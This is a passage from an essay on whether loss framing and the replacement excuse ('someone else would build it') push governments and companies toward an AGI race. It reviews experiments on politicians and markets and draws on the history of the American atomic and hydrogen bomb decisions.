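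Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the disease problem to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. According to the supporting materials, 41 percent of the 154 politicians who answered chose the gamble in the gain frame and 80 percent chose it in the loss frame. Among 1,557 citizens of the same countries, the figures were 36 and 71 percent. Politicians were somewhat more willing to gamble than citizens, and the frame affected their choices at least as much. The sample of politicians is small, so each of their figures has a margin of error of about 10 points. In Israel, where only 29 members took part, the difference between the frames was not statistically significant.

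These numbers also help show how much a frame explains after the fact. Suppose a loss frame never makes anyone more cautious. Then 41 percent of the politicians would gamble under either description, 20 percent would take the sure option under either, and 39 percent would switch. About half of those who gambled in the loss frame (41 out of 80) would have gambled anyway.

| Who chose | Gambled in the gain frame | Gambled in the loss frame | Share of loss-frame gamblers who would have played safe in the gain frame |
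|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Tversky and Kahneman) | 28% | 78% | 64% |
| Citizens (Sheffer and colleagues) | 36% | 71% | 49% |
| Members of parliament (Sheffer and colleagues) | 41% | 80% | 49% |
| Average effect of 0.437 (Piñon and Gambara) | about 40% | about 60% | about a third |

So even if we knew that a minister had heard the options as losses and that the options were about equally good, we should be unsure whether the frame changed the decision. If the minister's own estimates clearly favored racing, the frame probably mattered even less.

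Accountability to the public did not clearly reduce the politicians' risk taking. When Sheffer and colleagues varied how accountable the members of parliament would be for their choice, 54 percent gambled in the high-accountability version and 60 percent in the low-accountability version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The same researchers also tested whether politicians persist with failing programmes. In a second round, 382 members of parliament considered a $500 million loan programme for small businesses that had recovered less than planned. Officials now wanted another $100 million, and 84 percent of the politicians voted to provide it, compared with 71 percent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians to escalate commitment, but two details justify caution. Officials in the scenario projected that the extra money would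 recover itself and the earlier shortfall, so voting for it was reasonable if one believed them. And if past losses were driving the vote, politicians should have been keener to continue when the shortfall was $200 million than when it was $50 million, but they were not.

Two more studies support the main result. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen gave 440 local politicians in the United States a modified disease problem, and framing the outcomes as gains or losses again changed their choices. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) gave Dutch members of parliament both gambles with real payments and invented political scenarios. The politicians' choices broadly followed prospect theory.

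Heads of government are harder to recruit for experiments, so in *Are World Leaders Loss Averse?* (2019), the economists Matthew Gould and Matthew Rablen studied the majority that leaders had agreed to require for passing European Union laws under the Treaty of Lisbon. A high threshold makes it easier for a government to block laws it dislikes but harder to pass laws it wants. Gould and Rablen calculated that the chosen threshold would make sense if the leaders weighed losses about 4.4 times as heavily as gains, more than twice the average in the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues.

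That figure depends on the bargaining model used to estimate it. Even an unbiased prime minister might want a strong veto, because voters punish unpopular European laws or because a bad law is hard to repeal. If the estimate is right, leaders accept deadlock to avoid a loss, which is closer to blocking a risky programme than to starting one.

Leaders also rarely decide alone, but their advisers may not correct for the effect of wording on a choice. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) compared individuals with groups that had a leader and groups that decided together. It tested several biases that can make foreign policy more aggressive, including risk seeking in losses. Both kinds of group were about as biased as the individuals, and more diverse groups did no better. The experiments used ordinary participants, however, who lacked the staff, weeks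 of preparation and rival departments of a real government.

The foreign-policy setting may weaken the framing effect. In *The Prospects for Prospect Theory* (2004), the political scientist William Boettcher ran experiments with foreign-policy problems and found only weak support for the way scholars of international relations use framing and loss aversion. One plausible reason is that people bring their own goals to such problems. Someone who cares about an ally's credibility or opposes the use of force can choose on that basis, however the options are worded. The disease problem gives respondents little to go on except the number of deaths.

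### Disputes about what the experiments measure

In *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argue that losses can matter more than gains, less than gains or equally, depending on the situation. Part of their case is that many supposed demonstrations of loss aversion fail to separate it from inertia. If mug owners refuse to trade for a pen, and pen owners refuse to trade for a mug, they may be averse to losing what they have, or they may just see no reason to bother trading.

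Kellen Mrkva and colleagues (2020) gave the reply with the most data, measuring loss aversion in five samples totaling 17,720 people. People at every level of knowledge and experience were loss averse on average, though those who knew more about the subject were less so. But *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (2024), by Jonathan Chapman and colleagues, gives Gal and Rucker some support. In representative surveys of Americans, about half of the respondents were not loss averse, a much larger share than in typical student samples. The average of about 2 from Brown and colleagues is therefore a poor guide to how loss averse any particular person is.

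This dispute matters less for the race argument than it may seem, because the disease problem would produce the same reversal even if Gal and Rucker were entirely right about loss aversion.

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) raises a deeper problem. Suppose 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 each and the rest are empty. Oprea offered subjects both a lottery, which pays the contents of one box drawn at random, and what he calls a mirror, which pays the average of all the boxes. The mirror pays exactly $2.50 with no risk, so a person's attitude to risk should not affect how much they value it.

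Subjects nevertheless made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. They behaved as if they were overweighting small probabilities and were loss averse, even though mirrors involved no probabilities and they could not lose. Subjects who made large errors with mirrors also tended to make them with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what prospect theory treats as a preference about risk is a mistake people make when a valuation is complicated.

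In a published comment, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues argued that many of Oprea's subjects had not understood the task, since about three-quarters had missed at least one comprehension question. Those who missed none valued the mirrors roughly correctly, but their valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory. On this reading, the errors with mirrors came from people who treated them as lotteries. If people who price mirrors correctly still show the pattern in lotteries, complexity in Oprea's sense can't be the whole explanation, although a defender could say that failing to understand a complicated payment is exactly the kind of mistake he has in mind.

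Decisions about AI could be distorted under either answer, but the remedies differ. If officials prefer to gamble when they face losses, one can show them the same choice framed as a gain and ask which preference they endorse. If the problem is complexity, they need simpler options and someone to do the arithmetic. A choice about AGI is far more complicated than one about 100 boxes, so Oprea's account would predict more errors, though not always errors that favor racing.

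Jack Levy, a political scientist who did much to introduce prospect theory to the study of war, doubts that laboratory results carry over easily to relations between states. In *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997), he notes that experimental subjects choose alone, between a few defined options, usually with known probabilities. Leaders have to invent the options and guess the probabilities. They seldom have a safe option, so they choose between risks of different sizes. The outcome also depends on what another government chooses at the same time.

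The research on groups shows that the bias can survive discussion, at least in simple tasks, but it doesn't cover the interaction between opponents, which matters most in a race. If a government accelerates because it expects its rival to accelerate, it may be playing its best move in a stag hunt. An experimenter who saw only the government's choice could mistake that for risk seeking. The reverse is also possible, since a government acting on a loss frame may provoke its rival into the acceleration it feared.

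Levy also explains how both sides can see themselves as losing at once. People tend to adjust quickly to gains and slowly to losses. A state that captures territory soon treats it as its own and would see giving it back as a loss, while the state that lost it still judges its position by the old border. Both then have a motive to take risks. A country with a new lead in AI and a rival that still compares its position to when they were level could be in the same situation.

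### Finding the reference point

The reference point is therefore crucial, and in a laboratory the experimenter supplies it. In the disease problem, the experimenter does this by describing outcomes as lives saved or as deaths. Nobody supplies one for a president, who could measure gains and losses from today's lead, last year's lead, parity or the dominance that advisers have promised.

In her case studies, McDermott tries to establish the reference point and the riskiness of the options separately from the choice, because inferring the reference point from the choice would let the theory fit almost any decision. She uses opinion polls, economic indicators and what leaders wrote and said at the time to judge whether a president was in a position of gain or loss. She then ranks the options by the spread of their possible outcomes, so an option with a very good best case and a very bad worst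 case counts as riskier than one with two middling outcomes. She compares the president's choice with the theory only after these steps.

Her clearest example is Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran in April 1980. The hostages had been held for months, negotiations had stalled, and Carter's popularity was falling in an election year. He had less risky options, such as continued sanctions, but chose a military rescue that could have freed everyone or ended in disaster. The mission ended in disaster. She contrasts this with the Suez crisis of 1956, when a popular and secure Dwight Eisenhower refused to join Britain and France in using force against Egypt.

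The method is an improvement, but the link it draws between polls and reference points is weak. Polls show that Carter was in political trouble, but not that he compared the rescue with the situation before the hostages were taken. A rational president might also have tried the rescue because he believed that diplomacy had failed. Eisenhower had strategic and moral objections to the Suez operation that didn't depend on his popularity. The two presidents also differed in many ways besides their reference points.

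In their work on Dutch politicians, Linde and Vis address a related difficulty, that a politician can be gaining on one measure while losing on another. A party may be rising in the polls while its policies are failing. Similarly, an AI company can have record revenue while losing its technical lead, and a government can be ahead in AI models but behind in electricity. Anyone who chooses the measure after seeing the decision is again choosing whether the decision-maker counts as gaining or losing.

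Good evidence of a reference point would be a memo or minute, written before the decision, in which the author states what they regard as normal or owed. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the decision changed when the reference point did, while the options and the estimates of the rival stayed the same. Public speeches are weaker evidence, because an official who already favours a programme may talk about losing to persuade a legislature, even if that framing played no part in the official's own choice.

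### The size of the effect and its limits

The experiments suggest that when a sure option and a gamble are about equally good, and the chance of loss is moderate or high, describing them as losses makes more people gamble. The increase is around 20 percentage points in pooled studies, and was 39 points among members of parliament and 50 among Tversky and Kahneman's students. At least one careful experiment found almost no effect. The effect has appeared among citizens in many countries, elected politicians and small groups, but the results from foreign-policy problems are weaker.

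It is much less clear how bad a gamble can become before the frame stops mattering. Respondents to the epidemic question accepted a gamble with 80 expected deaths to avoid 75 certain deaths, so the option they chose was only modestly worse. Similarly, the invented country with a nine-month lead accepts a 38 percent chance of losing everything when the break-even point is 33 percent. These results don't suggest that a change of wording would make most people accept a gamble several times worse than the safe option. The theory predicts caution when there is a small chance of a very large loss, but the results of the replication across 19 countries were least reliable at low probabilities.

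None of these studies tested AI developers or the officials who make AI policy, so applying the results to them is an extrapolation. The effects could be weaker or stronger in these groups. Knowledge of the subject might make them less sensitive to wording, as it made people somewhat less loss averse in the samples of Mrkva and colleagues. But wording still affected how members of parliament answered the disease problem, despite their political experience, and people who build AI also have money, careers and reputations that depend on the choice. An inexpensive experiment could settle part of this by giving researchers and officials the same slowdown proposal, with half reading how much of the lead would be kept and half reading how much would be lost.

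## Experiments on the excuse that someone else would do it

The race argument may also make people feel less responsible for building dangerous AI first, if they believe a rival will build it anyway. The replacement excuse is the thought that an act is permissible because someone else would otherwise do it. It relies only on the inevitability premise, not on gains or losses, so it can appeal even to a person who sees AGI purely as an opportunity and isn't afraid of losing.

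Politicians have used the excuse to defend arms sales. In 2016, some British members of parliament wanted to suspend sales to Saudi Arabia after allegations of war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries would quickly take Britain's place and would have fewer scruples about humanitarian law. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, cite this as an example of "replacement logic". Johnson's version also includes the premise that the replacement would behave worse, which makes it very close to the AI race argument.

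### When the excuse is valid

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes no Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. For a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, the excuse can be valid, because refusing helps nobody if a substitute would certainly do the same harm. But a consequentialist can reject it in many real cases, because the substitute may be slower, not exist, or join in only because others already have. Falk and his co-authors accept that a claim like Johnson's could be true, but suspect that such claims are often just excuses.

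Others reply that an act can be wrong even if someone else would have done it. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped hide Enron's losses and went to prison for it, said the company would have found another CFO if he had refused. He added that this did not excuse him, just as a murderer is not excused because someone else would have killed the victim. This is a deontological view, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever the results of refusing.

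One attraction of the deontological view is that it stops everyone from being excused at once. If five companies build something disastrous, and each can truthfully say that the other four would have gone ahead without it, then accepting the replacement excuse means blaming none of them. But the deontological view may also require a careful developer to step aside for a reckless one, so people who invoke the excuse are not necessarily making a mistake. Experiments can show whether they act on it and whether they are right about what others would do.

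### Mice and markets

In 2013, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published the experiment that people most often connect with the excuse. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 124 people decided alone whether to let a mouse die for money, and 46 percent accepted €10 or less. Another 72 people took part in a two-person market, where a seller in charge of a mouse could sell it to a buyer. If they agreed on a price, they shared €20 and the mouse died. In this market, 72 percent of sellers were willing to trade, compared with 76 percent in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

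The thought that someone else would do it otherwise can't explain the result in the two-person market, although the website Lifehacker explained it that way. If the seller refused, nobody else could step in, and the mouse lived. A buyer could go to another seller only in the larger market, where the share of sellers willing to trade was just 4 percentage points higher. Most of the increase from 46 percent must have come from something else, perhaps bargaining or sharing the decision with another person. Traders in the two-person market who let a mouse die did report a less troubled conscience than people who had done so alone.

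Even the increase is disputed. Falk and Szech compared one decision made alone with repeated decisions in a market. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) report in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* that Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found that the difference disappeared when people repeated both kinds of decision. Ziegler and his co-authors also had people repeat both, and still found a difference, though a smaller one.

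### Groups in which one person is enough

The later study by Falk and colleagues is a better test of the excuse. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly students. Of these, 124 each decided alone whether to save a mouse and earn nothing, or take €10 and have it killed. The other 128 were in groups of eight, each responsible for eight mice. Each member could take or refuse €10, but if even one took it, all eight mice died.

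Of those who decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money, compared with 58.6 percent of those in groups. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). The number of people who decided alone and the share of them who took the money are the same as in the 2013 study, so the two studies may share those participants.

The group members' choices followed their beliefs about one another. Suppose someone would give up €40 to save eight mice. Alone, they should refuse the €10. In a group, their refusal saves the mice only if the other seven refuse too, so giving up €10 is worth it only if the chance of that is at least 25 percent. People who thought the chance was low took the money much more often. But 18 percent of those who were sure their choice made no difference still refused.

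A consequentialist would call this a reasonable response to being in a group. In a second version of the experiment, Falk and colleagues found that most people greatly overestimated the chance that their own refusal would matter. Another 87 people, who only read the instructions and guessed, made similar estimates, so the participants don't seem to have adjusted their beliefs to suit themselves. Even more of them might have taken the money if their beliefs had been more accurate.

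All the mice died in all 16 groups, but this may not show a large effect of the excuse. One person taking the money was enough to kill a group's mice. Even if group members had taken it only as often as people deciding alone, 46 percent of whom did, there would have been less than a 1 percent chance that all eight members of a group would refuse. However, the people deciding alone had only one mouse to save. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 9 percent would have let eight mice die for €10 if the decision had been entirely theirs. At that rate, nearly half the groups would have saved their mice. This estimate comes from a fitted model, so it is much less certain than the 46 percent.

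In the second version, people chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. In the groups of eight, all the donations were lost if anyone took the money. Some groups decided simultaneously, while in others members chose in turn, knowing the earlier choices. Afterwards, most participants unexpectedly had to choose again. The table shows the share who took the money.

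| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40% | about 40% |
| In groups, all at once | 58% | 71% |
| In groups, taking turns | 72% | 86% |
| First member to choose, when taking turns | 43% | 77% |

The last row may be the most relevant to a race. Members who chose first behaved almost like people deciding alone, perhaps because they hoped to set an example or didn't want to be the one who destroyed the donation. In 15 of the 17 groups whose first member refused the money, someone later took it. In the second round, most first members took it themselves. A company that held back once and watched its rivals go ahead might likewise not hold back the next time.

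Group size also matters in the model that Falk and colleagues fitted to the mouse experiment. In a group of eight, the model has one equilibrium, in which nearly everyone who cares only about consequences takes the money. In a group of three, it has three equilibria, in which 14, 66 or 86 percent do. As in a stag hunt, people in the smaller group may hold back if they expect the others to. The smaller group is the closer comparison to frontier AI, which only a few companies develop, but these predictions depend on estimates of how much students in Bonn cared about mice.

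### Whether social norms limit the excuse

The excuse might have less influence on people who already regard an act as clearly wrong. In a 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that participants did not use the excuse when a social norm classified the selfish choice as immoral. Without such a norm, participants were more likely to choose selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) are more cautious, concluding only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

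Ziegler and his co-authors found that a norm was not enough. Their markets had five buyers and five sellers, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Each trader could trade once per round in one version and three times in another. In a third, any trader could make all 15 possible trades, so if one person refused a trade, someone else could make it. Trades became less profitable as a round went on, until the buyer and seller had only €0.20 to split.

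When traders could easily replace one another, 83 percent attempted trades with tiny profits, compared with 16 and 32 percent in the other two markets. Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so different standards don't explain the gap. To test whether beliefs about others were responsible, Ziegler and colleagues showed some traders results from an earlier session in which many people had traded, and showed others results from a session with little trading. The first group became more active than the second.

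These results are hard to reconcile with the 2017 paper. Perhaps a norm can stop someone from making a single selfish choice but weakens as they watch others trade round after round. In any case, there is no settled norm against building AGI, so even Bartling and Özdemir's results give little reason to think a norm would restrain AI developers.

Unlike a change to the market, a message can suggest the excuse without changing what refusal achieves. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tested such messages on 2,369 Germans, who chose between cheaper products and alternatives with lower carbon emissions. The choices were hypothetical, but a random fifth of the participants had one choice converted into a cash payment or a donation to climate projects. Some participants read that a flight from Munich to Paris would leave anyway, and that someone else might take it if they didn't.

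That message raised the share who chose the flight over the train by 5.5 percentage points. A similar message raised the share who chose a standard T-shirt over an organic one by 5.4 points, which was only marginally significant, and the message about imported apples had no clear effect. Telling people instead that the seat might stay empty raised the share who chose the flight by 12.1 points. So the replacement excuse was not especially persuasive here, at least when people were told only that someone else "might" step in.

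Someone who sincerely believes that holding back alone is useless should support a rule that binds everybody. Holzmann (2026), in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, found a hint of the opposite. Participants made purchases that caused CO2 emissions, either as the only consumer in a market or as one of two, and then voted on a carbon price. When the revenue went into the general state budget, support was 5 points lower among those who shared a market. The effect did not appear under two other uses of the revenue, so it could be a fluke. If it holds up, it would be a reason to doubt that people who use the excuse will support a common limit.

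### Survey experiments on the AI race

Experiments about the AI race itself have measured opinions. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. In one part of the survey, they randomly assigned respondents to read a message about national advantage, the risk of war or common humanity, or to read none of these. Respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and how much they agreed that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

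The messages mostly made little difference. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter that describes the experiment, reports one exception, "Treatment 2", which was apparently the message about the risk of war. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. Respondents who read it were also more likely to see investment and cooperation as alternatives, while the others agreed about equally with both.

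This is weak evidence against the idea that an appeal to national advantage easily makes the public want to race. The questions were about an arms race with China, so even respondents who had read no message were probably already thinking about the rivalry, and a short message could add little. Respondents also had nothing to lose by their answers, so an official deciding on a budget or a company deciding whether to release a model might react differently.

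The experiment also did not isolate the replacement excuse. A message about national advantage gives people a reason to want to win, whereas the excuse lets them feel less responsible for what they build. To separate the two, a researcher could tell one group that China will build AGI whatever the United States does, and another that American restraint would probably lead China to hold back. The researcher could then ask both groups how responsible they would feel for an accident and whether they support a slowdown, to test whether the excuse changes their policy views or only how responsible they feel.

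Public opinion may also have changed since 2019. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of Americans thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. People who thought China was more advanced outnumbered those who thought the United States was by about three to one, although many weren't sure. American companies had the strongest models at the time, so those who put China ahead were probably mistaken. If they support racing because they think their country is behind, correcting that belief might change their minds more than rewording the question would.

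## The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The United States twice built a nuclear weapon because its leaders feared that a dictatorship would have it first. The atomic bomb was a response to Nazi Germany, which turned out to have no serious bomb programme, and the hydrogen bomb was a response to the Soviet Union, which built its own within a few years. People who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI are invoking the atomic bomb, but the arguments for and against building the hydrogen bomb are much better documented.

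### The fear of a German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. It warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Its evidence about Germany was thin: Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium research.

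The evidence was limited at first, and Roosevelt responded modestly by appointing a committee, which approved $6,000 for research. He made the large commitment in 1941, after British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. McGeorge Bundy (1982), in The New York Review of Books, calls this a lonely decision that Roosevelt made out of "false fear" of what Hitler was doing.

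In 1942 German officials judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they left their physicists with a small reactor project that never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies were unaware of this, but they knew that Germany had uranium, excellent physicists such as Werner Heisenberg, and control of the Norwegian plant that made most of the world's heavy water, a material useful in reactors.

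Building the bomb was reasonable given what Roosevelt knew, even though the fear was mistaken. In the expected-value model above, building could be the better choice even when the rival was only about one-third likely to build, and few outcomes in 1941 looked worse than Hitler having the only atomic bombs. Describing the same options as gains seems very unlikely to have changed Roosevelt's mind.

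*The Decision to Risk the Future* (Kuznick, 2007) recounts that J. Robert Oppenheimer urgently visited Arthur Compton, who directed the atomic research in Chicago, in the summer of 1942. Rough calculations had suggested that a nuclear explosion might start a runaway reaction in the oceans or the atmosphere. Compton wrote in his memoir that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance. He never had to make that choice, because more realistic calculations that summer indicated that the danger wasn't real, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989).

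### Why the work continued

By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large-scale bomb effort. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer evidence, and a mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies through Europe to get it. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of Weizsäcker, whom Einstein's letter had mentioned, in Strasbourg in November 1944 and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Goudsmit later recalled telling an American officer that the United States would now not need to use its own bomb, and the officer replying that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

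Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. The Independent quotes him on his first reaction to fission: "My fear was that someone would put the idea into practice". By 1944 he thought the Germans were unlikely to be first, because the bomb was taking the Americans so long. According to the profile *Joseph Rotblat*, he stayed on because the Germans might still find a shortcut. When he learned late that year that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

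*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's recollections, lists the reasons he heard from colleagues who had also feared a German bomb but stayed on the project. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Others hoped it would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. Some agreed that the project should stop but worried about their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide.

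These are one man's memories, written down decades later, so we can't judge from them how common each reason was. But none of the reasons is that a rival would otherwise build the bomb. The war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, and a person could hold it in good faith, but it was new, and work on the bomb did not pause while anyone examined it.

American officials also had a new rival in the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944, when the Soviets were still allies, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue them. On 31 May 1945, three weeks after Germany surrendered, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told a government committee that the country should push nuclear research and production as fast as possible "to make certain that we stay ahead". The committee generally agreed, according to minutes that Galison and Bernstein quote.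 These officials were treating an American lead as something to protect before anyone had tested an atomic bomb.

### The debate over the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most American atomic scientists had estimated in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years. Nearly everyone in Washington was still astonished, he adds, because officials had forgotten the estimate or had never heard it. Many officials had relied on the nuclear monopoly to offset the larger Communist armies.

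On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his fellow commissioners to respond with an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The weapon, also called the Super, would use a fission explosion to ignite a much larger fusion explosion. Strauss wanted to commit about as much money and talent as had gone into the atomic bomb. "That is the way to stay ahead," he wrote, in a memo that Bundy quotes.

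The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for advice. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October. They estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight opposed developing it (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They noted that adding fuel would make the bomb more powerful without any known limit, so using it would kill civilians on an enormous scale.

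Six of the eight advisers, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unqualified promise never to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, a lawyer asked Oppenheimer in 1954 whether this meant they opposed only a crash programme, and he answered that they opposed the programme itself. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

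The majority answered the race argument mostly by disputing the comparative-harm premise. They doubted that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within a decade, but their case didn't depend on that. They wrote that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super.

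Galison and Bernstein report that Lee DuBridge, one of the six, later estimated the Super's military value. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a Super with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would destroy only 100 times the area. Few targets were that large, and DuBridge thought 30 atomic bombs could do the same damage to any realistic target. Each Super would use fissionable material and reactor time that could have made eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would cost a half to a third as much for the same destruction.

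The advocates feared what would happen if only the Soviets had the Super. Edward Teller, its most persistent champion, wrote on 13 October that if the Soviets demonstrated one first, "our situation will be hopeless". The chemist Harold Urey warned that the Soviets would then probably demand surrender. "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race," he said, in a statement that Time reported. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set out both premises of the race argument in a single paper. They called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and argued that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it.

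A written exchange between Strauss and another commissioner, the physicist Henry Smyth, shows where the two sides disagreed. Strauss asked whether the Super was within Soviet capabilities and whether it was reasonable to assume that the Soviets might undertake it. Smyth wrote "yes" to both questions. When Strauss asked whether the United States could afford not to have one, Smyth wrote "I don't know" and asked in return whether the country could afford the international situation it was helping to create.

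The commissioners split three to two against the Super on 9 November. President Truman then appointed a committee of three: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. On 31 January 1950 they recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal was reluctant, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." Bundy attributes this account to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, so the exact words are uncertain.

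The shortness of the meeting is a little misleading, because Truman had been leaning towards the Chiefs' position since at least 19 January. But if the account is accurate, his question was too narrow. He asked whether the Soviets could build the weapon, but not whether they would do so if the United States held back, or how much worse off the United States would be if they did.

### Whether the Soviet Union would have held back

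The Soviet Union did build the hydrogen bomb, so the inevitability premise held. But the United States was building one too, and the strong version of the premise is about what would have happened if the United States had not been.

Soviet interest in a hydrogen bomb began well before Truman's decision. In October 1945, according to Physics Today, the head of the secret police had a physicist prepare questions about a superbomb to put to Niels Bohr. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the government assigned Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, to study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible in June 1948. The historian David Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Russia has declassified extensive records of the early project. Those records make it hard to argue that Truman started the Soviet programme.

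American work did influence the Soviet hydrogen bomb program. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* reports that Soviet leaders took information from the spy Klaus Fuchs as proof of an intensive American effort, and strengthened their own by adding the team that Sakharov joined. At the time, the American project had low priority and had produced nothing usable. The Soviet leaders had overestimated it, much as the Americans had overestimated Germany's atomic bomb project. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government adopted a formal plan, described in Physics Today, that set 1954 as the target for a full-scale device. The timing suggests that the announcement added urgency to work already under way.

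Some American officials expected this but were not deterred. Paul Nitze, who was about to take over policy planning at the State Department, advised Acheson that American work would very likely speed up the Soviet effort, but that the United States could not let the Soviets get ahead. His predecessor, George Kennan, thought the Soviet Union would not proceed if the United States held back. Acheson's assistant, R. Gordon Arneson, wrote in the Foreign Service Journal (1969) that Kennan conceded four years later that he might have been wrong. Arneson never shared Kennan's hope. In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1990), he said that the four State Department officials who worked on the decision all felt there was no real choice.

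Sakharov's judgment is the best-known evidence against Kennan. He thought Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation as "a clever feint" (quoted in EncycloSearch) or as stupidity, and would have pressed ahead either way. Sakharov knew the programme from the inside and later became a critic of the Soviet state, so he had no obvious motive to excuse American hawks. But he was a young theorist in 1950, far from Stalin's decisions, and he was interpreting Stalin's character long afterwards. He was probably right about a unilateral promise, but his view is weaker evidence about the mutual pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, because the United States never offered one.

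### What waiting would have cost

| Date | Country | Test | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first true superbomb | 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer cake", partly thermonuclear | 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a design suitable for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true Soviet superbomb | A few megatons |

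Strauss believed that Truman had decided "in the very nick of time", since a Soviet thermonuclear test followed the first American one by less than a year. But the Soviet device, known as the layer cake, was a large fission bomb that ignited a small amount of fusion fuel. Its yield was 400 kilotons, according to sakharov.space, and the United States had already tested a more powerful bomb that used fission alone. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) therefore puts the gap between corresponding American and Soviet designs at three years.

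York asked what would have happened if the United States had followed the committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested a superbomb in November 1955. The Americans would have detected the layer cake test in August 1953, realised that the bomb was partly thermonuclear and begun a crash programme. At their actual pace after 1950, they would have had their own superbomb by April 1956. York thought September 1955 was also possible, because computers had improved and theoretical work would have continued. The committee had also supported testing "boosted" fission bombs, which use a little fusion fuel, so the Americans would have had experimental results to build on.

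The United States would therefore have tested its superbomb somewhere between two months before the Soviets and five months after them. York considered a few months unimportant, since going from a first test to a large arsenal takes years and the United States had more production capacity. Its atomic bombs would have deterred an attack in the meantime. He thought it more likely that the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958 without the American test to show them that a better design existed. He also saw some chance, though much less than even, that Eisenhower and Khrushchev could have agreed to stop the weapon.

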